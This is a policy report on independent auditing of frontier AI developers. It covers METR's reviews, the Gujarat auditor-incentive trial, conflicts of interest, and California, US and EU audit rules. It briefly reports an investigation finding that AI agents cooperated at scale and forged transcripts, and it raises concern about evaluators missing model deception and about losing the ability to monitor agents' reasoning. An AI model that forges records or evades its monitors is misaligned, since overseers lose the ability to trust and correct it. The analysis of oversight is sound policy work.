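| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed was just below two | Anthropic withdrew "negligible" as its answer about training pressure; the staff survey lost much of its force | The survey answers, from public documents |
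| *Frontier Risk Report* | Tests of internal models at four companies | It answered METR's own question instead of testing one company's claim | The reasoning, but only the evidence that companies approved |
| Hugging Face investigation | The scale of the agents' cooperation, and the forged transcripts | It replaced theft of solutions as the main explanation | Little, because OpenAI holds the transcripts |
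| Study of Anthropic's research speed | A near-doubling once unreleased models count | It made "not yet twice as fast" doubtful as a description of October | Part of the analysis of test scores |

Some of the new information came out almost by accident, because METR had to describe the models behind its estimate to explain it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October 2026. Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by the models on sale would have missed much of the acceleration.

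METR did not conclude in any of these engagements that a developer had called a dangerous system safe. This may mean that the developers were right, but short reviews are also unlikely to overturn a claim that the risk of catastrophe is very low. A reviewer can't observe such a small probability and would need strong evidence to reject the company's estimate. The claims that support the estimate are easier to test, and most of the problems METR found were in those claims, specifically in a survey, an answer about training, and a figure that Anthropic had rounded in a reassuring direction.

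Readers can check METR's arguments more easily than its evidence. They can look up the survey answers in the system card and decide whether METR's criticism was fair, but nobody outside OpenAI can reread the Hugging Face transcripts to check what the investigators thought the agents' motive was. In the study of research speed, even people with full access disagreed. Most of the METR staff on the project thought progress had roughly doubled, but they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

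### One evaluator's judgement

METR did most of this work, so the findings cover loss of control and automated research, METR's specialities, more than biological weapons or the theft of models. Any weakness in METR's methods could also affect several of the results. If METR tends to overlook a certain kind of deception, for example, it could do so at all four companies, and the agreement between its reports would be misleading.

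Using the same evaluator repeatedly also has advantages. METR adapted its list of assumptions for Anthropic from one it had used with OpenAI's GPT-5, and it judged the redactions in two sabotage reports by the same four criteria. When it reviewed Anthropic's next report, it also knew how the company had conducted its earlier staff survey. A new evaluator would have had to learn all this in a few weeks.

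METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It doesn't depend on them for money, but it has a reason to be cautious in its criticism, because a developer unhappy with a report could refuse access next time and METR has no legal power to insist. METR still published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also expected to find less acceleration, so its estimate of a doubling didn't simply confirm what its staff already believed.

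## Choosing and paying auditors so that they report bad news

An audit firm that depends on developers' fees has more to lose than METR does by publishing findings that developers dislike. Suppose such a firm finds that a developer's filters were off on one medium-sized platform. The firm could defend either a qualified or an adverse opinion, and the developer argues for the qualified one. The firm's $6 million-a-year contract is up for renewal in the spring. To keep the contract without lying, the firm could accept a weak explanation, skip a test that would take another two weeks, or choose the milder of two fair descriptions.

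Audits can become lenient even if no auditor gives in to this pressure. If five honest firms differ in strictness and a developer hires whichever wrote the mildest reports last year, the published audits will be milder than the firms' average judgement. If other developers do the same, the strict firms will run out of clients.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best evidence that different incentives produce more honest audits comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required many high-polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

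Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

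The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
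4. From the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, with 73% just below it, but the colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

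The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

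Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. The average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

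The trial can't show how much each part contributed, or which one a government could drop to save money, because the researchers introduced the first three together and added the fourth for every auditor in the new system. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and a bribe as well. Some separate, non-randomised evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped under the new system and stayed flat under the old one.

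The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as auditors and back-checkers starting to collude.

The Gujarat system would be harder to copy for AI audits than for pollution audits. Anyone with the right instruments can repeat a pollution reading, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is hiding its goals. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant, and it had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world. Still, Gujarat already certified auditors, limited their terms and threatened them with decertification before the experiment began, yet the audits were unreliable. Similar rules for AI auditors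 could fail too if developers choose and pay the auditors and nobody checks their work.

### Rating agencies and Arthur Andersen

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor, as Scholl describes. The agency would lose that business immediately, whereas any penalty for an inflated rating was years away and too small to threaten its survival.

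Duflo and colleagues cite research consistent with this account. One study compared a rating agency paid by the companies it rated with another paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. A rule against making the audit fee depend on the result would not have removed this conflict of interest.

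Accenture's work for Anthropic creates a similar conflict. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, and NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. A harsh report could put that relationship at risk as well as the evaluation fee, though this doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient. Neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

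### When access matters more than money

Even an evaluator with enough donations to do without developers' fees needs developers' permission to examine unreleased models. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asks what they avoid saying as a result.

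METR acknowledges this pressure. NPR quotes its disclosure that access to non-public models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies."

The Hugging Face investigation shows how this can affect a report even when the developer doesn't pay the auditors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it, but they stood by their findings.

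Their concern was reasonable, since a harsher report might have prevented the next outside investigation, and they were unusually open about it. But a reader can't tell which sentences would have been blunter if the law had required OpenAI to give them access.

Developers can also limit an audit by restricting the auditor's time. SecureBio agreed to test an earlier Astra model in five business days and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that laws should require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

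If the law required audits, a developer couldn't refuse them, but it could still replace an auditor it disliked. It might also cooperate less willingly. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done only to satisfy the law. That makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

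### Shares, jobs and friendships

Many people qualified to audit frontier developers used to work for one and still own shares in it. A lead auditor who holds $2 million of a developer's shares and expects a damaging report to lower the share price by 5% would expect to lose $100,000 by publishing it. Selling the shares first would remove this conflict of interest, but former employees often can't sell quickly because many of these companies are private.

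Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them. This would keep more specialists available, but someone with a large holding could still do important work on the audit. The rules would also have to cover indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes the developer.

Past and future jobs create similar conflicts. Miles Brundage led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, according to MINT Research. Such experience helps an auditor know where to look, but the auditor may have to judge former colleagues. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have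 probably met during their careers.

Friendships between auditors and company staff are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Under its new conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. A complete ban on such relationships might leave too few people to do the work.

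### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on the developer's employees to tell them what isn't in the records. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

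OpenAI says it investigated thoroughly and found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns and says it has never fired anyone for that. The Wall Street Journal's sources, as cited in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

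The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and the researchers deny that OpenAI's stated reasons were the real ones. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify working less with METR. OpenAI did include METR among its assessors in November, though for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

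The dismissals could make auditing harder even if OpenAI's account is true. In their letter, the researchers warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said some feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less to an auditor.

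A developer could reduce employees' fear of being punished for talking to auditors by specifying in writing what they may disclose and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. It could still dismiss someone who leaked source code. An independent body could review the dismissal of any employee who had recently worked with an auditor, with access to the evidence the company won't make public.

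### What evaluators have asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, recommends the AEF-1 standard as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers. METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and four other organisations founded the Forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 prohibits payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also lists questions about the conditions of each evaluation.

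One of these disclosures made SecureBio's four-day test public. Readers could compare the four days with the 20 that AEF-1 says are often necessary and give the results less weight. But SecureBio still had only four days to work, since a voluntary standard can't make a developer provide more.

In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking developers to give evaluators full editorial control, broad access and protection from retaliation. Developers and evaluators were then still negotiating editorial control. The letter also asked developers to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. It has no legal force, but a small evaluator can cite its terms when a developer offers less.

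### Comparing the remedies

The table compares seven ways to make auditors more independent. The cost of an extra audit comes from the earlier staffing calculation.

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | A fund chooses and pays the auditor, so an unhappy client can't withhold the fee | About $10 million to $50 million per large developer | Developers can leave a voluntary fund or gain influence over its board |
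| Levy | The law makes every developer pay | Similar sums, plus the cost of collection | It needs legislation, and politicians could divert the money |
| Random assignment | The developer can't shop for a lenient auditor | Each new auditor has to learn how the company works | It changes little if only two or three auditors are qualified |
| Cap on revenue from one client | The auditor can afford to lose any one client | The auditor has to find and serve more clients | It doesn't cover free access to models |
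| Cooling-off period | Fewer auditors judge recent colleagues or a likely next employer | Some specialists can't work for months or years | Friendships may outlast it |
| Several auditors with equal access | Readers can compare a mild report with a stricter one | About $6 million for each extra thorough audit, and a greater risk of leaks | All the auditors may have the same blind spot |
| Signed opinions | A named person answers for the conclusion | Almost nothing | A signature means little if nobody checks the work |

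Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a pooled fund. The twelve thorough audits in the staffing calculation would cost $74 million a year, or about $12 million for each of six developers, which is near the bottom of Koivula and Tlaie's range. But a developer that rents its processors has less capital spending than one that buys them, so the formula should count rent too.

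Deciding who controls the fund would be harder. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it with advice from industry and civil society, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. Developers all benefit from lenient audits, even though they compete with one another, so they shouldn't have a majority on the fund's board.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has little financial reason to investigate the risk of a catastrophe that would cost a hundred times that limit.

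Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The six companies in the White House accord are instead due to hire their own auditors by then.

A cap on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client would be hard to meet in such a small industry. Financial auditors often use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet the 15% limit, and ten to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher cap, or that auditors could also work for companies outside frontier AI.

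Random assignment also works less well when there are few auditors, and developers' worries about secrecy could reduce the number further. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If only three teams could examine biological risks and two were busy elsewhere, the third would get the job whatever the method of assignment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. A three-year term would suit AI better than a new auditor every year, provided the developer couldn't end it early.

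Equal access matters because a developer can otherwise reward friendly auditors with more access. Anthropic, for example, will consider giving SecureBio more access after its first review. Anthropic may want to build trust gradually, but SecureBio now has a reason to make a good impression. If every qualified evaluator got the same access from the start, a favourable report wouldn't earn SecureBio extra access.

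Cooling-off rules could allow exceptions for scarce skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question instead of leading the audit. The subcontractor might then make the real decisions while the lead auditor leads in name only. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to sign the findings, and they cite evidence from financial auditing that such signatures improve results.

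Combining a pooled fund or levy, multi-year random assignment and back-checks would come closest to the Gujarat system. A non-profit could choose and pay the auditors, so the government would need few extra staff for that. Most of the government's work would be the back-checks, for which the staffing calculation includes nine specialists.

### Does a market in auditors reward leniency?

Keller Scholl doubts that licensing can make a market in auditors work. People who buy buildings want strict fire codes, he argues, because they don't want their buildings to burn down. But a business might choose an AI system with minimal oversight because it thinks the developer has concentrated on useful features, and because other people would bear much of the damage from a catastrophe.

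Scholl points out that credit rating agencies had this problem too, even though they had government approval. He also doubts that regulators punish auditors enough. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined only $745,000. Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because too few would remain. A regulator with only a few AI auditors would face the same difficulty.

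Defenders of licensed auditors accept much of this. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Under Fathom's proposal, an auditor could lose the government licence it needs to operate, and with it all its clients, over one lenient report. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, evaluators have to test AI systems repeatedly because the same input can produce different outputs. Repeated tests would give a regulator more chances to notice an auditor whose results don't hold up.

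The Gujarat trial supports part of each argument. Auditors there could already lose their certification, but they still filed false reports when hardly anyone checked their work. Scholl is therefore right that a licence alone isn't enough. But the same firms reported much more truthfully under the new system, so private auditors don't have to be lenient.

Random assignment can also leave auditors a commercial reason to develop better methods, which Scholl fears it would remove. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, auditors could earn more by being accurate, even though they couldn't compete for plants. An AI audit fund could likewise give higher fees or more assignments to auditors whose findings were confirmed by back-checks, so that auditors would still compete, but to satisfy the fund instead of the developer.

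The fund would need a way to measure auditors' accuracy, which is harder for AI than for pollution. It could secretly have a few people at the developer create a known fault, such as a test account without filters, and see whether the auditor reported it. This would reward auditors for finding the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant. It would reveal much less about how well they judge whether a model has hidden goals, because nobody yet has a reliable answer to check their judgment against.

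## Registering auditors and giving audits consequences

Even an accurate audit changes little if the developer can ignore it. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants probably cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. AI developers in the United States seldom face such a threat. As of December 2026, American law specifies who may audit an AI company in more detail than what happens after an unfavorable audit. The European Union has tougher penalties but lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own systems.

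### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create two tiers of AI auditor. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory public register. SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier, in which the state designates some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit.

From 1 January 2029, California will allow only registered auditors to carry out a "covered AI audit". The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Another state law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a check on whether Anthropic follows its framework would probably count. A test of whether Claude can help someone make a pathogen probably wouldn't, so an unregistered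 evaluator could still do it.

An earlier version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), had a broader definition that covered audits of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The final definition is about the company's controls, which may all work as designed while the model remains dangerous.

A registered auditor has to give the developer a signed report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must also suggest remedies for any faults in the report, where appropriate. The auditor keeps the report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years but doesn't have to publish them or send them to the state. An investigator could ask for them after an accident, but until then the audit firm and the developer may be the only ones who know that the developer did badly.

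The independence rules address several of the conflicts of interest that worry critics of paid audits. Auditors may not assess their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as one. They can't assign anyone who had a material role in the audited work at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking one only while they are working on the audit.

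If an auditor breaks these rules, the state's Government Operations Agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Two firms doing identical audits could therefore be overseen by different authorities.

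Registration fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but they could still be high for a small evaluator. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and the state recovered the full cost from them, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Large accounting firms could pay this more easily than a new non-profit, so the state may have to subsidise the register if it wants more specialists.

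### What an IVO gains

An auditor that wants to become an IVO must show the agency that it can assess the risks of AI systems and choose suitable ways to measure them. The developer may pay it at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending IVOs, and these must consider false statements in reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

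SB 813 doesn't specify whether free computing counts as payment. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens, and OpenAI paid for the credits. An evaluator can hardly investigate without computing, but a developer could also reward a friendly evaluator with more of it. The agency could settle this by requiring IVOs to disclose the value of everything they receive.

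Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes to its governance or funding. It doesn't have to report what it found at particular developers, so legislators may not learn from these reports whether any company is safe.

California's SB 53 originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

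### The executive order and its expert report

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state officials to bring their deadlines forward. A legal summary on Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 as the new date for the IVO criteria, eight months earlier than the law required. It gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. December is more likely, because the original deadline was January 2029 and Newsom said that oversight of auditors would move up "by a full year", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

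In the order, Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on stronger laws. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the questions included whether independent monitors should work inside AI companies and whether developers should have to build an emergency shut-off. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a shut-off.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on schedule in mid-November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who has argued for licensed private regulators since 2019. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting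 even stronger* (2026).

Regulators would also learn much more than they do under the September laws. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a model's immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it unless a judge suspended it.

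CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* states that the state could revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or expertise. The report also recommends that California consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting developers hire their own.

The report also proposes funding a public computing service called CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. This would be a mistake while audits are voluntary, because it would raise the price of something the state wants developers to buy. Even if audits were compulsory, a developer could reduce the surcharge by negotiating a smaller audit. A levy based on revenue or computing power would avoid both problems.

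None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom leaves office soon. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention compulsory audits.

Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May in which companies that pass earn a mark of trust, according to Fathom. The Illinois law that takes effect in 2028 is stricter than any of these because its audits are compulsory.

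### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. National Law Review describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should then hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee make sure that managers fix any problems.

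Sending the findings to the board is sensible, because the executive who wants to release a model may not be the best person to decide whether a bad audit should delay it. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do after a bad report. The committee could postpone the release or accept the managers' assurance that they will fix the fault later, and no one has to tell the public or the government which it chose.

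The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, names no agency to supervise it and sets no qualifications for auditors. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had misled investors or customers about its audits. The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

### Bills before Congress

Federal legislators have proposed more demanding systems. On 4 June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal testing centre would license IVOs to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. According to Fathom, an IVO that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court for penalties or an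 order to stop.

The same two legislators also support Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that the bill would write testing requirements into federal law, and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, had called for a committee vote. The June draft would have the federal centre set safety outcomes. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Without such standards, an auditor may have to judge a developer against the developer's own framework, which the developer can rewrite.

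Transformer compares the FRONTIER Act with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law as of 4 December.

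Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which it circulated in Congress and which leaked in October. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web, although the policy framework Anthropic published in June called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient auditor. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was imprecise.

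These proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear, as when Apollo Research had too little time to assess Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator under a system like Schiff's could withhold approval until Apollo had finished. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the government would probably have lost in court, since an unfinished assessment doesn't prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Requiring approval therefore gives developers a reason to grant auditors time and access, whereas they may gain by granting less if they can release a model unless someone proves it dangerous.

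Requiring approval could also delay safe models along with dangerous ones if the regulator had too few staff to read the reports. A deadline would help only if the law specified what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would let a developer benefit from delay, while automatic refusal could keep a useful medical model off the market just because the regulator was late.

### Outside evaluation in the European Union

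The EU regulates general-purpose models separately from AI systems built for a particular use. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Under the code, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must test it internally and have qualified outsiders evaluate it.

The code makes an exception when the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. It makes another when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Since evaluators are scarce, developers may be able to use this second exception often. Regulators should ask which evaluators the developer approached, what it offered them and when.

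The developer reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office, so a public authority sees more than it would under California's current law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, or 300 times the cost of a thorough audit in the earlier staffing calculation. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

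A bad evaluation result isn't in itself a breach of the Act. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in one of its duties, for example by finding a serious risk and doing too little to reduce it. This is reasonable, because a developer that could be fined for every bad result would prefer evaluators who found nothing.

The Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which checks them against the legal requirements before they go on sale. Most developers, including those that make hiring tools, can do this themselves as a first-party assessment. For some biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, an outside assessor called a notified body must take part if the developer hasn't fully applied the official technical standards. Notified bodies also assess AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

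National authorities designate the notified bodies, but the developer chooses and pays one. A bad result has an immediate effect, because the developer can't legally sell the product in the EU without the certificate. Certificates last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties, which will now apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

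The table compares the main routes. The Californian proposal and the federal draft would both need new legislation.

| Route | Who must be audited | Who may audit | Standard | Who sees the report | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's current law | Nobody | Registered auditors, for covered audits | State law and industry standards | The developer | Nothing automatic |
| California's expert proposal | Major frontier developers | Licensed IVOs, perhaps assigned by the state | Set by the state | State regulators | State action, including a shutdown in an emergency |
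| White House accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Anyone the company chooses | Whether the company's controls work as intended | A committee of the board | The committee should ensure repairs |
| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers | IVOs licensed by the federal centre | Outcomes set by the federal centre | Attorneys general learn of violations and imminent threats | Court orders or penalties |
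| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Qualified outsiders the developer finds | The code and the developer's own risk limits | The AI Office | Fines or restrictions if the developer has broken the Act |
| EU high-risk rules | Makers of some biometric systems and regulated products | Notified bodies | The AI Act and official technical standards | The developer, and authorities on request | No certificate, so no legal sale |

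### Pressure from buyers and insurers

A government can also give audits consequences by refusing to buy AI systems that haven't been audited. This takes less legislation than a licensing system, and one state's requirement can influence how a developer treats all its customers. In March 2026 California asked two departments to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. The American Bazaar reports that these would let companies "attest to responsible AI governance". An attestation is a company's claim about itself, so the state would learn more by requiring a recent third-party audit with a stated assurance level.

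Buyers have less power when there are few sellers. A department that relies on one of six frontier developers may find it hard to cancel the contract over a qualified opinion. Buyers also care mostly about the product they use, so their requirements could miss a more dangerous unreleased model. A contract can cover the whole company, but the developer might then decide one state's business isn't worth the trouble. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, although that is much easier than refusing to buy a popular model.

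Insurers can reward a good audit with a lower premium. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $200 million and estimates a 2% chance each year of paying the full amount. It would need about $4 million a year to cover its expected losses. If it lowered its estimate to 1% after an audit, it could reduce the premium by $2 million, enough to pay for a $1 million audit at AAL-2. The insurer would want to read the report before lowering the premium, so at least one outsider with money at stake would see the findings.

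Insurance can't replace regulation, though, because insurers pay only up to the policy limit and so have little reason to look into disasters that would cost much more. Governments could require developers to buy more cover, but insurers may refuse to sell it for risks nobody knows how to price.

### Should passing an audit protect a developer in court?

Legal protection is the most controversial incentive. An early version of SB 813 would have let a developer sued for personal injury or property damage use certification by a state-approved private body as a defence to liability. A later version weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. In the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

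Suppose an AI agent wipes a small clinic's records a month after its developer passes an audit, and the clinic sues. Under the early version, the developer could have won by showing its certificate, even if its engineers had ignored a warning the week before. Under the presumption, the clinic would have had to prove the developer was careless, which would be hard without the developer's internal messages. Under the final law, a court can consider both the audit and the ignored warning.

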